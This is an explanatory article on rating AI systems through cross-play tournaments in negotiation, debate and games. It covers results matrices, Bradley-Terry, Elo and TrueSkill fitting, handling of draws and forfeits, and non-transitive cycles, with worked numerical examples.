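# Cross-play tournaments for rating AI systems in negotiation, debate, persuasion and other adversarial tasks

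## What a cross-play tournament is and what it records

A cross-play tournament measures AI systems by having them compete against one another. The organisers pair the systems in negotiations, debates, games or other contests, and record who won or how much each side gained. They then use the results to compute a rating for each system that is meant to reflect its strength.

Researchers use tournaments mainly for tasks that have no answer key. The right answer to a multiple-choice question is the same whoever else sits the exam. In negotiation, however, outcomes are "jointly determined by both parties, precluding a fixed answer key", as Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) write in *PieArena*, a negotiation benchmark adapted from business-school exercises. If a seller would accept anything above $80 and a buyer would pay up to $120, a price of $110 gives the seller three quarters of the $40 at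 stake. But the price alone does not show whether the seller bargained well, because a timid buyer might have paid $118 and a stubborn one might have walked out at $95.

Debate also needs a judge, either a person or a model, to decide who won, and the opponent's arguments determine which replies are good. In persuasion, the result depends on whether a listener's opinion changes. *SOCIALGYM* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026) avoids the need for a judge by using 22 social games, from the Prisoner's Dilemma to Werewolf, in which the rules alone determine the winner. The result still depends on the opponent, since a model that wins at Werewolf against weak players may lose to strong ones, and He and colleagues ran a tournament for that reason.

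Because the entrants are tested against each other, a contest gets harder as they improve, whereas a fixed exam stops being informative once most models get nearly everything right. In *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence*, Google gives this advantage as a reason for building Game Arena, its platform for matches between models.

### Agents, roles, pool and schedule

Each competitor is an *agent*, which is a model together with its prompt, tools and settings. The same model can do much better or worse when these change. Zhu and colleagues rated 13 models twice, once on their own and once with added software that tracked the negotiation and planned each round. In negotiations over several issues at once, ERNIE-4.5 ranked twelfth when no model had the software and seventh when all of them did.

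A *match* is one contest between agents, and a *role* is the side an agent takes in it, such as buyer or seller, first or second speaker, werewolf or villager. Roles usually differ in difficulty and can call for different skills. In The Resistance, a game in which hidden spies try to sabotage a team's missions, He and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini was the best of ten models on the Resistance side, with a rating of 1296, but ranked only near the middle as a spy, with 1076. Qwen2.5-3B, a far smaller model, was about equal to it as a spy, with 1050, but came last on the Resistance side, with 603.

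The *opponent pool* is the set of agents entered. The *schedule* sets which of them meet, in which roles and how often. In a *round-robin*, every pair meets, and it is balanced if all pairs meet equally often. Zhu and colleagues had every model play every other model six times in each role and split the opening turn evenly. With 13 models, there are 156 ways to fill the two roles with different models, so each negotiation scenario took 936 matches.

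### The results matrix

The organisers can put all the results into one table, the *results matrix*. The entry in row *i* and column *j* is the share of matches that agent *i* wins against agent *j*, with a draw counting as half a win.

Suppose four negotiators, A, B, C and D, play a tournament. A negotiator wins a match by taking the larger share of the surplus, and each plays both roles equally often against every opponent. A beats B in 70% of their matches, B beats C in 70%, and C beats A in 70%. D loses to A 90% of the time, to B 60% and to C 75%.

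| Wins of row against column | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | – | 70% | 30% | 90% |
| **B** | 30% | – | 70% | 60% |
| **C** | 70% | 30% | – | 75% |
| **D** | 10% | 40% | 25% | – |

Each entry and its mirror image across the diagonal add up to 100%, so four agents yield six separate results, and *n* agents yield *n*(*n* − 1)/2. D is the weakest in head-to-head play because it loses to everyone. The other three form a cycle, where each of them beats one of the other two and loses to the other, so the table doesn't identify a best negotiator.

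A table like this also loses information. It merges the two roles, and it counts a 51–49 split of the surplus the same as a 95–5 split, which is why Zhu and colleagues fitted their ratings to the shares rather than to wins. It also doesn't record how large the surplus was, so two agents that missed a deal better for both of them still produce one winner and one loser.

### Cross-play and self-play

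*Cross-play* means matches between different agents, while *self-play* means matches between an agent and a copy of itself. Self-play results go on the diagonal of the matrix, and cross-play results go in all the other cells.

The term "cross-play" comes from research on cooperation rather than competition. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) studied whether separately trained agents could work together without having met. In their simplest example, two strangers each choose one of ten identical levers, and both get a point if they pick the same one. Two agents that train together soon settle on a lever and score every time. When one of them is paired with an agent from another training run, the score falls sharply, because nothing in the game indicates which lever to choose.

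The same thing happened in Hanabi, a card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own and must share information through a small number of hints. Hu and colleagues trained twelve agents with one standard method, varying the network design and the random starting point. The agents averaged 23.97 points out of 25 with their training partners, but only 2.52 when Hu and colleagues paired them with one another, "a process we refer to as *cross-play*". The agents had invented private codes. One agent hinted a particular colour to mean "discard your first card", but its new partner read the hint as an instruction to play the second.

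Work on coordination still uses the matrix this way. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues, 2026) averages the diagonal to get a self-play score and the other entries to get a cross-play score, and treats the difference as a measure of how much the agents rely on arbitrary conventions. In most of this research, all the agents come from a single training method. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) distinguishes this from cross-play between agents trained by different methods, which is much closer to a tournament between models from different companies.

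When researchers applied the term to competitive tasks, the diagonal lost most of its use. Hanabi partners share one score, so a high self-play score reflects some skill. But in a contest with one winner and one loser, an agent wins exactly half its matches against its own copy, averaged over both roles, however good it is, so the diagonal above is blank. Self-play is still useful in bargaining for measuring how much value the two sides create together. Zhu and colleagues use it for this, calling it "mirror-play", but rank the models by cross-play.

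### One fixed opponent

Testing every agent against the same opponent takes fewer matches than a cross-play tournament. He and colleagues list several earlier benchmarks that did this, including MAgIC, which used GPT-4 as the opponent, and LLMArena, which used GPT-3.5. The scores form only one column of a full results matrix, so they depend on which opponent the designers chose, though they can look like general measures of ability.

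In the example, a tester who uses D as the fixed opponent gets the order A (90%), C (75%), B (60%). With B as the opponent, the order is A (70%), D (40%), C (30%), which puts D ahead of C even though D loses to all the others.

The clearest measurements of how much this matters with real models come from customer-service tests, where the partner is not an adversary. In τ-Bench, an agent handles requests such as returning an order while a second language model plays the customer. This test has an answer key: the agent succeeds if the shop's database ends up in the one correct state and the customer has received all the required information. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) kept GPT-4o as the agent on all 115 retail tasks and changed only the model playing the customer.

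| Model playing the customer | Success rate of the same GPT-4o agent |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 67.0% |
| GPT-4o | 67.8% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 71.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.9% |

The top and bottom rows differ by nearly 9 percentage points, even though the agent was the same in both. That gap is based on three runs per customer model, and the results for three of the four models overlap. Seshadri and colleagues also caution that they cannot tell whether Sonnet 4.5 is a more capable customer or whether its training data included the tasks.

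They then replaced the simulated customer with people on 18 tasks, which they had chosen so that GPT-4o succeeded half the time on average with a GPT-4o customer. With American participants, the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time. The averages are close, but the results on individual tasks did not match well. On tasks where the agent had failed in all five simulated runs, it succeeded with 30.8% of the people. Some of that improvement would probably appear with any customer, because tasks chosen for repeated failures tend to go better the next time.

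*UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) found a wider spread in a larger experiment. It used GPT-5.5 as the agent in 375 customer-service tasks and paired it with seven different simulated customers. The agent's average score ranged from 0.644 to 0.796 depending on the customer, and from 0.588 to 0.886 on the retail tasks alone. The customers' most frequent fault, giving information before the agent asked for it, barely affected the score. Customers less often gave up early or dropped their goal, but when they did, the agent's pass rate was about 50 percentage points lower.

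Each study tested only one agent, so neither shows that a different partner would have changed the order of several agents. There is some evidence that it need not. *Proactive Agent Research Environment* (2026), a test of assistants that offer help unasked, found success rates of 13% to 26% with Claude playing the user and 11% to 44% with Qwen, but the order of the assistants was the same under all three user models tried. This is reassuring for service tests but less so for adversarial ones, because a simulated customer works from the same script whatever the agent, while an opponent trying to win can exploit a weakness that one agent has and another lacks.

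### Voting arenas

The best-known ranking of language models resembles a cross-play tournament but differs from one in an important way. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a website where a visitor types a request, receives answers from two anonymous models side by side, and votes for the better one. Visitors can also declare a tie or say that both answers are bad. The site, now called Arena, reveals the models' names only after the vote. The operators collect the votes in a win matrix and fit ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that many tournaments also use.

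But the two models in a voting arena never interact. Each answers the visitor without seeing the other's answer, so the rival affects only the vote. In a negotiation, an agent may bluff, concede or walk out depending on who it faces. A voting arena therefore measures which answers people prefer, and a high ranking there is not direct evidence that a model can hold a price against a determined buyer.

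Arenas and tournaments both record comparisons rather than absolute marks, and arena votes suggest why that is sensible. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, examined 1.26 million votes on pairs of models that had not changed between May 2023 and August 2024. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month as voters' standards rose. Yet in 2024, when people cast most of the votes, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner did not change. However, a results matrix built from comparisons has no outside standard, so if every agent in a pool became equally better at bargaining, the matrix could look the same as before.

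### Who enters, who meets whom, and how results become a rating

Every tournament's organisers have to make three choices, and each can affect the final ranking.

A tournament's organizers decide which systems enter, and that choice affects the ratings. The effect is clearest in the GLEE Competition, a contest in bargaining, negotiation and persuasion that scores each game by ranking the player's payoff against those other players got in the same situation and role. In *Beating the Pool, Not the Game*, Srivastava and Aqlan (2026) entered an agent that set its demands by what the pool usually obtained, which was often close to an even split. They then replayed its bargaining games with a version that demanded what game theory assigns to perfectly rational players. That version lost between 418 and 678 rating points, even in replays where the logs determined every move by the opponent. The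 theory assumes opponents who reason the same way, and the pool had few of them.

A tournament's format determines which agents play each other. Google launched Game Arena with a chess knockout between eight models, but it based the lasting leaderboard on a round-robin with more than a hundred matches per pair. Eight agents make 28 pairs, and a knockout plays only seven of them. The other 21 cells of the results matrix stay empty and have to be estimated or ignored.

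They also decide how to turn the matrix into a rating. The simplest rule is to average each row. In the four-negotiator example, this ranks A first with 63.3%, followed by C with 58.3%, B with 53.3% and D with 25%, even though C beats A in 70% of their matches. The average gives each opponent equal weight, so A's 90% against the weakest agent in the pool makes up for its 30% against C. Other rules weight the same results differently. The Werewolf leaderboard in Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* lists an "Equilibrium Rating", which belongs to a family of methods that set the weights on opponents by treating the results matrix itself as a game.

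## Elo, Bradley-Terry and TrueSkill ratings

A row average is a fair summary only if every agent has met the same opponents equally often, because an agent that has faced mostly weak opponents gets a high average without being strong. Most language-model tournaments therefore use Bradley-Terry, Elo or TrueSkill ratings. These methods assume that each agent's strength is a single number and that the chance of winning a match depends only on the strengths of the agents in it. A program then finds the strengths that best fit the results.

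### The Bradley-Terry model

The Bradley-Terry model gives each agent i a positive strength πᵢ. The chance that i beats j is i's share of their combined strength:

P(i beats j) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ)

An agent of strength 3 beats an agent of strength 1 in three matches out of four, at odds of 3 to 1. Taking logarithms turns this ratio into a difference. If θᵢ = ln πᵢ, the log-odds of i beating j are θᵢ − θⱼ, and

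P(i beats j) = F(θᵢ − θⱼ), where F(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

F is the logistic function, which converts log-odds into a probability. The model is *additive*, meaning that the log-odds of A beating C equal the log-odds of A beating B plus the log-odds of B beating C.

Elo points measure the same strengths in different units. *Drawn Games and Tied Pools* (Edwards, 2025) gives the usual conversion for chess, R = R₀ + 400 log₁₀ π, which makes one unit of θ worth about 174 points. A lead of 100 points means an expected win rate of 64%, a lead of 200 means 76%, and a lead of 400 means 91%. The 400 is a convention. *Understanding and Pushing the Limits of the Elo Rating Algorithm* (Szczecinski and Djebbi, 2019) notes that FIFA uses 600 for its ranking of national football teams, so a 200-point lead there means an expected win rate of 68%.

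The starting value R₀ is arbitrary too. The model uses only the differences between ratings, so adding 500 points to every rating doesn't change its predictions. In *CodeClash* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025), where language models write programs that compete with each other, the average rating is 1200. In *A Unified Arena for LLM Agents across Diverse Eurogames* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a tournament in ten strategy board games, the average is 1500. A rating of 1400 is therefore above average in *CodeClash* but below average in the Eurogames tournament, and comparing ratings from the two doesn't show how their agents would do against each other.

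The same problem arises inside a tournament if its pool splits into two groups that never meet. Adding 500 points to every rating in one group wouldn't change any prediction about the matches played, so the results can't show which group is stronger. Matches must connect the whole pool, at least through chains of shared opponents.

### Fitting the strengths

Let wᵢⱼ be the number of matches that i won against j. If the matches are independent, the probability of the whole set of results (the *likelihood*) is the product of the probabilities of the individual results. Its logarithm is

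ln L = Σ [wᵢⱼ ln F(θᵢ − θⱼ) + wⱼᵢ ln F(θⱼ − θᵢ)]

with the sum running over all pairs. Fitting the model means choosing the θ values that make ln L as large as possible. The function has a single peak, apart from the arbitrary starting value, so a program that keeps climbing will find it. At the peak, the slope for each agent is zero, which gives

sᵢ = Σⱼ nᵢⱼ F(θᵢ − θⱼ)

Here sᵢ is agent i's total score and nᵢⱼ is the number of matches it played against j. The fitted ratings are the ones at which every agent's predicted total equals its actual total.

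One simple procedure starts with all strengths at 1 and repeatedly replaces each πᵢ with sᵢ divided by the sum over opponents of nᵢⱼ / (πᵢ + πⱼ). In the four-negotiator example, counting each cell as one match, the total scores are A 1.90, C 1.75, B 1.60 and D 0.75. The first pass divides each total by 1.5, giving strengths of 1.27, 1.17, 1.07 and 0.50. With further passes, the strengths converge to the ratio 3.54 : 3.01 : 2.57 : 1 for A, C, B and D. On an Elo scale with an average of 1500, the ratings are A 1576, C 1548, B 1520 and D 1356.

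*Accelerated MM Algorithms for Ranking Scores Inference from Comparison Data* (2019) shows that this procedure converges quickly when every competitor plays every other, but can converge much more slowly when only a few matches link one part of the pool to another. Standard statistics software can also fit the model as a logistic regression. *SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does this with researchers' votes on pairs of AI-written answers to scientific questions.

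### Why a balanced round-robin ranks by total score

In the example, the order of the ratings is the same as the order of the total scores. This happens in every balanced round-robin, and the condition for the peak shows why. If every pair plays n matches, then

sᵢ = n Σⱼ F(θᵢ − θⱼ), summing over every agent except i

Adding n/2 to both sides is equivalent to assuming that each agent also played n matches against a copy of itself and won half. The sum on the right then covers the whole pool, so it is the same function of θ for every agent. This function increases with θ, so an agent with a higher total must have a higher rating.

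Edwards calls this property "Consistency" and says any good rating model should have it. Tang, Wang and Jin (2025), in *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, prove it for random pairings in which every player is equally likely to meet every other, and their proof does not require the Bradley-Terry model to be true. So if the schedule is balanced, fitting the model gives the same ranking as a simple points table. The model also estimates how far apart the agents are, and it corrects for the strength of the opposition when the schedule is unbalanced.

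### Agents that win or lose everything

An agent that wins all its matches has no finite Bradley-Terry rating, because raising its rating always makes its results more probable. Butler and Whelan, in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, describe such cases, in which the fitted probabilities reach 0 or 1. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) gives the exact condition for avoiding them, which comes from a 1957 paper by Ford. If an arrow is drawn from the winner to the loser of every match, there must be a path along the arrows from each agent to every other.

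In Zhang and colleagues' tournament, Qwen3.7-Plus came last in all 12 of its three-player matches of the board game Century: Spice Road, so its best-fitting rating for that game would be minus infinity. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by regularising the fit, adding a penalty for extreme ratings. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (2026), a study of language models on Google's Game Arena, also uses regularised Bradley-Terry ratings for individual games.

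### Draws

A draw usually counts as half a win for each side. Zhao and colleagues get the same effect by duplicating every vote and splitting the ties equally between the two models.

Szczecinski and Djebbi derived how often draws happen under this rule. In the model that matches it, i wins with probability F², loses with probability (1 − F)² and draws with probability 2F(1 − F), where F is short for F(θᵢ − θⱼ). Two equal agents would draw half their matches, which is far too many for some games and too few for others. F is still the expected score, so a 200-point lead in a game with draws means an expected score of 0.76 per match, and the chance of an outright win is lower than that.

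Davidson's extension of Bradley-Terry includes draws explicitly, with a parameter ν for how common they are:

P(i beats j) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ + ν√(πᵢπⱼ))

P(draw) = ν√(πᵢπⱼ) / (πᵢ + πⱼ + ν√(πᵢπⱼ))

When ν is zero, Davidson's model is the ordinary Bradley-Terry model. Edwards objects to Davidson's model using an example of two players who play 72 games. If one wins 48 and loses 24, the estimated strength ratio is 2, or 120 Elo points. If the same player instead wins 32, loses 8 and draws 32, the score is still 48 to 24 with draws as half wins, but Davidson's model gives a ratio of 32/8 = 4, or 241 points. The estimated gap doubles, even though draws ought to suggest that the players are close. Edwards recommends first estimating the strengths, with draws as half wins, and then using those strengths to estimate how common draws are.

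### Bootstrap intervals

Ratings from a few dozen matches depend partly on luck. Organisers usually estimate how much by *bootstrapping*. They pick matches at random from the results, allowing repeats, until they have as many as they started with, then refit the ratings. They repeat this many times and use the range containing the middle 95% of an agent's ratings as its confidence interval.

Zhang and colleagues resample whole matches rather than individual pairwise results, because the three pairwise results from a three-player match share the same deal of cards and the same players. They do this 5,000 times per game. Their two leading agents, both running GPT-5.6-Sol but with different software around it, outranked 75.6% and 75.4% of their opponents. The interval for the difference runs from −8.6 to 9.3 percentage points, so the tournament doesn't show which is better. In CodeClash, bootstrap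 runs agreed on the order of a pair of models more than 98% of the time.

A narrow interval means only that a similar set of matches would produce a similar rating. The rating can still be wrong if the model has the wrong form. Tang and colleagues built an example in which uneven pairings put two players in the wrong order, with intervals that do not overlap.

### Elo's match-by-match update

Arpad Elo devised his rating system for chess in 1959, when refitting every player's rating after each game would have been impractical. His method adjusts only the two players who have just met. The modern version first calculates the expected score,

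E = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − own rating)/400))

and then updates the rating:

new rating = old rating + K × (actual score − E)

K scales the rating change after each game. Suppose a player rated 1500 beats one rated 1700, with K = 32. The lower-rated player's expected score was 0.24, so the win adds 32 × 0.76 = 24.3 points. The new ratings are 1524.3 and 1675.7. If the favourite had won, it would have taken only 7.7 points from the other player.

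This update is a small step towards the Bradley-Terry fit. For a single match, the slope of ln L with respect to θᵢ is the actual score minus the expected score. Elo's rule moves the rating in that direction and does not use the match again. Szczecinski and Djebbi derive the rule this way, as *stochastic gradient* estimation, a general technique for fitting a model one observation at a time.

Elo counts each match once, using the ratings at the time, so the order of matches affects the result. Suppose two agents start at 1500 and play ten matches with K = 32. One wins the first five and the other wins the last five. A Bradley-Terry fit rates them equal, but Elo puts the winner of the last five about 50 points ahead. Reversing the order would put the other agent ahead by the same amount. In CodeClash, Yang and colleagues fitted all the results at once so that the ratings wouldn't depend on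 match order or the choice of K. Giving recent matches more weight can help when rating people, whose strength changes, but it mostly adds noise when rating a fixed agent.

### TrueSkill

With a single K, Elo changes a newcomer's and a veteran's ratings by the same amount after they play each other, although a first match reveals much more about the newcomer. *TrueSkill*, by Herbrich, Minka and Graepel, presents a system developed for Microsoft's Xbox Live gaming service that also tracks how uncertain each rating is.

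TrueSkill stores two numbers for each player, an estimate of skill (μ) and the uncertainty in that estimate (σ). These are the mean and standard deviation of a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, over the player's possible skill. Every player starts with μ = 25 and σ = 25/3, or about 8.3.

**Performance noise.** A player's performance in a match varies around their skill, following another bell curve with a standard deviation β of about 4.2. The higher performance wins. The chance that player 1 beats player 2 is

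Φ(t), where t = (μ₁ − μ₂)/c and c² = 2β² + σ₁² + σ₂²

Φ is the cumulative Gaussian curve, which plays the role that F plays in Bradley-Terry.

**Update after a win.** If player 1 wins, the estimates move apart:

μ₁ rises by (σ₁²/c) × v, and μ₂ falls by (σ₂²/c) × v

The factor v is the height of the standard bell curve at t divided by Φ(t), and it is larger when the result is more surprising. Each player's σ² also shrinks by the fraction (σ²/c²) × v(v + t). The exact updated beliefs are not bell curves, so TrueSkill replaces them with bell curves of the same mean and spread. Because of this approximation, the order of matches can still affect the ratings somewhat.

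When one newcomer beats another in TrueSkill, the winner's estimated skill μ rises from 25 to 29.2 and the loser's falls to 20.8, while the uncertainty σ falls from 8.3 to 7.2 for both. If a newcomer instead beats an established player with μ = 30 and σ = 2, the newcomer's μ rises by 7.5 to 32.5, but the established player's falls by only 0.4.

**Draw margin.** A player wins by outperforming the opponent by more than a set margin, and anything closer is a draw. Herbrich and colleagues choose the margin to match how often draws occur in the game. A draw between players with different skill estimates moves those estimates closer together.

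**Teams.** TrueSkill models a team's performance as the sum of its members' performances, so it can update individual ratings from team results. A sum doesn't suit every game. Winn's *Extensions to the core model* gives the example of a race in which only the fastest team member counts, so the team's performance should be that of its best member.

TrueSkill can rate games with more than two players. It assumes that players finish in the order of their performances, so it only has to compare each player with the one who finished next. If the winner outperformed the runner-up and the runner-up outperformed the player in third, the winner must also have outperformed the player in third.

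For leaderboards, Xbox Live used μ − 3σ, a cautious estimate that starts at zero and rises as a player proves their skill. On test data from the video game Halo 2, TrueSkill predicted most results slightly better than Elo. It got the order wrong in 32.4% of cases in one-on-one games, compared with 33.2% for Elo, and in 30.8% compared with 32.1% in eight-player free-for-alls. In four-against-four matches it did slightly worse, with an error rate of 35.2% compared with Elo's 34.9%. Most of those matches were capture-the-flag games, and Herbrich and colleagues suspect that adding up the members' performances did not suit that type of game.

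### How language-model arenas rate games with many players

*TextArena* (Guertler, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) uses TrueSkill for a large collection of text games, some for teams or more than two players. It reports that TrueSkill reached reliable estimates faster than Elo in its experiments. *MINDGAMES* (2026) describes a competition built on TextArena that used TrueSkill to rate 944 agents in games for two to six players, including Secret Mafia, a hidden-role game like Werewolf. CodeClash uses TrueSkill only for its six-player matches.

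Zhang and colleagues convert each match's finishing order into pairwise results. If three agents finish in the order X, Y, Z, that counts as three wins: X over Y, X over Z and Y over Z. A tie counts as half a win. They then fit ordinary Bradley-Terry ratings to these results. The method is easy to implement and check, but it scores an agent that finished last because two rivals teamed up against it the same as one that lost to each rival separately.

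In *ChessArena*, Liu, He and colleagues (2025) use Glicko, an older extension of Elo that also tracks uncertainty. By matching a new model with opponents of similar strength, they get a rating they consider reliable within about 30 games.

### Are results additive?

A single number can summarise an agent's strength if results are additive, matches are independent, each agent's strength is fixed, and every loss means the same thing.

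The cycle among negotiators A, B and C violates the first premise. If results were additive, A's results against B and B's against C would imply that A beats C about 84% of the time, but A wins only 30%. The fitted ratings predict a figure in between, 54%, which wrongly makes A the favorite.

Tang and colleagues tested whether the Bradley-Terry model fits real results from chess, Go, tennis, Scrabble, StarCraft, Hearthstone, the board game Renju and Chatbot Arena. They estimated ratings from half the matches, then checked whether adding these ratings as extra inputs improved the model's fit to the other half. If the Bradley-Terry model were correct, the extra inputs would improve the fit only by chance. The tests rejected the model for all eight datasets, although Hearthstone and Chatbot Arena passed the basic version and failed only with inputs designed to detect cycles.

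They then compared how well the methods predicted the next result. The vector method gives each player several numbers instead of one, so it can represent cycles. The pairwise method uses only the two players' past results against each other. In the table, lower scores are better, and always predicting 50% scores 0.693.

| Data | Average matches per player | Elo | TrueSkill | Vector | Pairwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
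| Renju | 50 | 0.604 | 0.600 | 0.611 | 0.669 |
| Tennis | 53 | 0.624 | 0.621 | 0.637 | 0.682 |
| Chess | 125 | 0.639 | 0.631 | 0.639 | – |
| Hearthstone decks | 4,626 | 0.690 | 0.689 | 0.685 | 0.685 |
| Chatbot Arena votes | 23,157 | 0.661 | 0.661 | 0.661 | 0.662 |

Methods that give each player a single rating often predicted best even though their assumptions were false. Tang and colleagues explain this by splitting prediction error into the part caused by the model's wrong form and the part caused by learning its parameters from limited data. A thousand players need only a thousand ratings, but they form 499,500 pairs, most of which may never meet. With so little data per pair, the simpler model's smaller learning error more than makes up for its wrong form. In simulations with more matches per player, the richer methods could predict better than Elo.

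Methods richer than Bradley-Terry brought no improvement on Chatbot Arena, despite its plentiful data, because its votes depart from the Bradley-Terry model too little to matter much for prediction. This supports using Bradley-Terry for voting arenas, but the result may not hold where agents respond to each other, as in negotiation or Werewolf.

A tournament between language models usually has few models and so few pairs, which weakens the case for relying on a single rating per model. With ten matches per pair, the standard error of a win rate can be as high as 16 percentage points, so combining results across opponents helps. The standard error falls below 2 points with a thousand matches per pair, and a pair's own win rate will then usually predict a rematch better than the ratings do.

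### Are matches independent, and is strength fixed?

The likelihood treats matches as independent, but matches in a series can affect one another. A CodeClash tournament has 15 rounds, and each model keeps editing the same program throughout. Claude Sonnet 4.5 won 71% of its rounds overall but less than a third of those that followed a loss. For o3, the figures were 65% and 26%. Some of this drop would appear even if the rounds were independent, because a model that has just lost is more likely to be facing a strong opponent. But a weak program carried over between rounds would also produce runs of losses. In that case, treating all 15 rounds as separate matches would make the ratings look more certain than they are. Yang and colleagues instead compute their ratings from the share of whole tournaments each model won.

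Assuming fixed strength is more reasonable for language models than for people, since a model whose weights and settings stay the same doesn't practise or get tired between matches. The assumption fails if an agent keeps notes from earlier matches or its developer updates it during the tournament. The MINDGAMES organisers let teams revise their agents during an open first stage, then froze the entries and reset all the ratings for the final.

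The same agent's strength can also vary by game. In the board-game tournament, GPT-5.6-Terra outranked 75.0% of its opponents on average in Century, Brass and Ark Nova, but only 36.8% in Azul, Harmonies and Carcassonne. Its average over all ten games was 50.2%, which wrongly suggests that it was mediocre in every game.

### Does every loss mean the same thing?

A model can lose because its opponent played better, or because it ran out of time or made an illegal move. Most rating systems count these losses the same. Suppose one agent forfeits 30% of its matches through formatting errors and wins 70% of the rest, against opponents that never forfeit. It wins 49% overall, so it would get the same rating as an agent that never forfeits and wins 49% of its matches against the same opponents, even though the first agent plays better in the matches it completes.

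*A Statistical Framework for Game-Based AI Evaluation*, published in 2025, separates losses caused by time-outs or repeated invalid moves from losses in matches that finish properly. One part of its statistical model estimates the chance that a match ends prematurely, and the other estimates the chances of a win, draw or loss in matches that finish properly. Both parts describe AI models and games using the same small set of skills, so the framework can measure an agent's *reliability* (avoiding failures) separately from its *proficiency* (winning valid games). The paper applies the framework to about 38,000 TextArena matches in 30 games, involving 57 AI models and human players.

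The final-stage results in MINDGAMES show how much forfeits can matter. The table covers the top-ranked agent in each game among entries limited to small open-weight models.

| Game | Matches played by the top-ranked agent | Matches that ended through an opponent's error |
|---|---|---|
| Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma | 195 | 0 |
| Colonel Blotto (dividing troops between battlefields) | 98 | 1 |
| Codenames (word clues) | 69 | 34 |
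| Secret Mafia | 130 | 61 |

In Secret Mafia, matches that ended early lasted fewer than three turns on average, compared with 8 to 12 for a normal game, which left little time for deception or detective work. The organisers concluded that the ranking in that game mainly reflected which agents survived other agents' mistakes. They suggest interpreting any leaderboard this way if more than about 30% of its games contain errors and the typical failure comes before the halfway point.

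The rules for handling errors affect these figures. The Prisoner's Dilemma had no forfeits partly because the software replaced every invalid move with "cooperate". Google's Game Arena, as *Game Arena* (2026) describes it, allows a few retries after an invalid response, while CodeClash gives the round to the opponent. In ChessArena, a few models ranked below a player that chose legal moves at random, mainly because they forfeited games by failing to produce a legal move. Such failures should count against an agent when someone is deciding whether to deploy it. But better formatting instructions or a check on the output may be enough to fix them, and neither would help an agent that keeps losing games it completes.

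## Cycles in which no agent is strongest

No rating list can represent the cycle among negotiators A, B and C, because any order of the three gets at least one pairing wrong. A cycle is the most visible departure from the rating model, but results without one can also produce ratings that predict outcomes badly or even put two agents in the wrong order.

### Between no cycles and additivity

Suppose A beats B in at least half of their matches, and B beats C in at least half of theirs. Theorists distinguish three increasingly strict conditions on how A should then do against C:

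- *No cycles*: A beats C at least half the time.
- *Strong stochastic transitivity*: A beats C at least as often as A beats B, and at least as often as B beats C.
- *Additivity*: the log-odds of A over C are the sum of the other two log-odds.

| A over B | B over C | A over C | Strictest condition met |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 30% | none (a cycle) |
| 55% | 95% | 55% | no cycles |
| 60% | 60% | 61% | strong stochastic transitivity |
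| 60% | 60% | 69% | additivity |

In the third row, Bradley-Terry predicts that A will beat C 69% of the time, because A's odds against B and B's odds against C are both 3 to 2, and multiplying them gives 9 to 4. The true figure is 61%. Fitting the model to all three results gives 57%, 57% and 64%, so every prediction is slightly off, but the order is right. In a balanced round-robin, the order is always right when strong stochastic transitivity holds. An agent that beats another does at least as well as that agent against every third agent, so its total score can't be lower, and the ratings follow the total scores.

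The second row is worse, because the fitted ratings put B first even though A beats both opponents. A's win rates add up to only 1.10, while B's add up to 1.40 because B beats C almost every time. The ratings predict that A wins 39% of its matches against B, when it actually wins 55%. A cautious negotiator that narrowly beats every opponent could have results like A's.

Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022), in *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive*, use examples of this form to show that Elo can misrank agents even without a cycle. This can happen at moderate win rates. If A beats both B and C 55% of the time, Elo ranks B first once B beats C more than 65% of the time.

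### Splitting the results into ratings and a remainder

*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) gives an exact test for additivity. The test converts every win rate to log-odds, then adds the log-odds of A beating B, B beating C and C beating A for each triple of agents. Ratings can reproduce the whole results matrix only if this sum is zero for every triple. For the three negotiators in the cycle, the sum is 2.54, or about 0.85 per pair.

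The same work also measures how much the ratings miss. It uses the *Hodge decomposition*, which splits any complete table of log-odds into differences between ratings and a remainder that no ratings can explain. Each agent's rating is the average of its row of log-odds, counting the diagonal as zero, and these averages are also the least-squares fit to the table. In the four-negotiator example, the ratings are 0.55 for A, 0.10 for B, 0.27 for C and −0.93 for D.

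| Pair | Actual win rate | Log-odds | Rating difference | Remainder | Win rate predicted from ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 70% | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 61% |
| A over C | 30% | −0.85 | 0.27 | −1.12 | 57% |
| A over D | 90% | 2.20 | 1.47 | 0.72 | 81% |
| B over C | 70% | 0.85 | −0.17 | 1.02 | 46% |
| B over D | 60% | 0.41 | 1.03 | −0.62 | 74% |
| C over D | 75% | 1.10 | 1.20 | −0.10 | 77% |

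The ratings pick the wrong winner in two of the six pairings. (The Bradley-Terry fit in the previous section gave A a 54% chance against C. Least squares weights the results differently, which is why it gives 57%.)

Each agent's remainders sum to zero. A does better than expected from the ratings against B and D, by 0.40 and 0.72, and worse against C, by 1.12. Because the remainders do not affect any agent's average, no adjustment of the ratings can account for them. The ratings part and the remainder are also orthogonal, so their sums of squares add up to the total. Here the ratings account for 60% of that total and the remainder for 40%.

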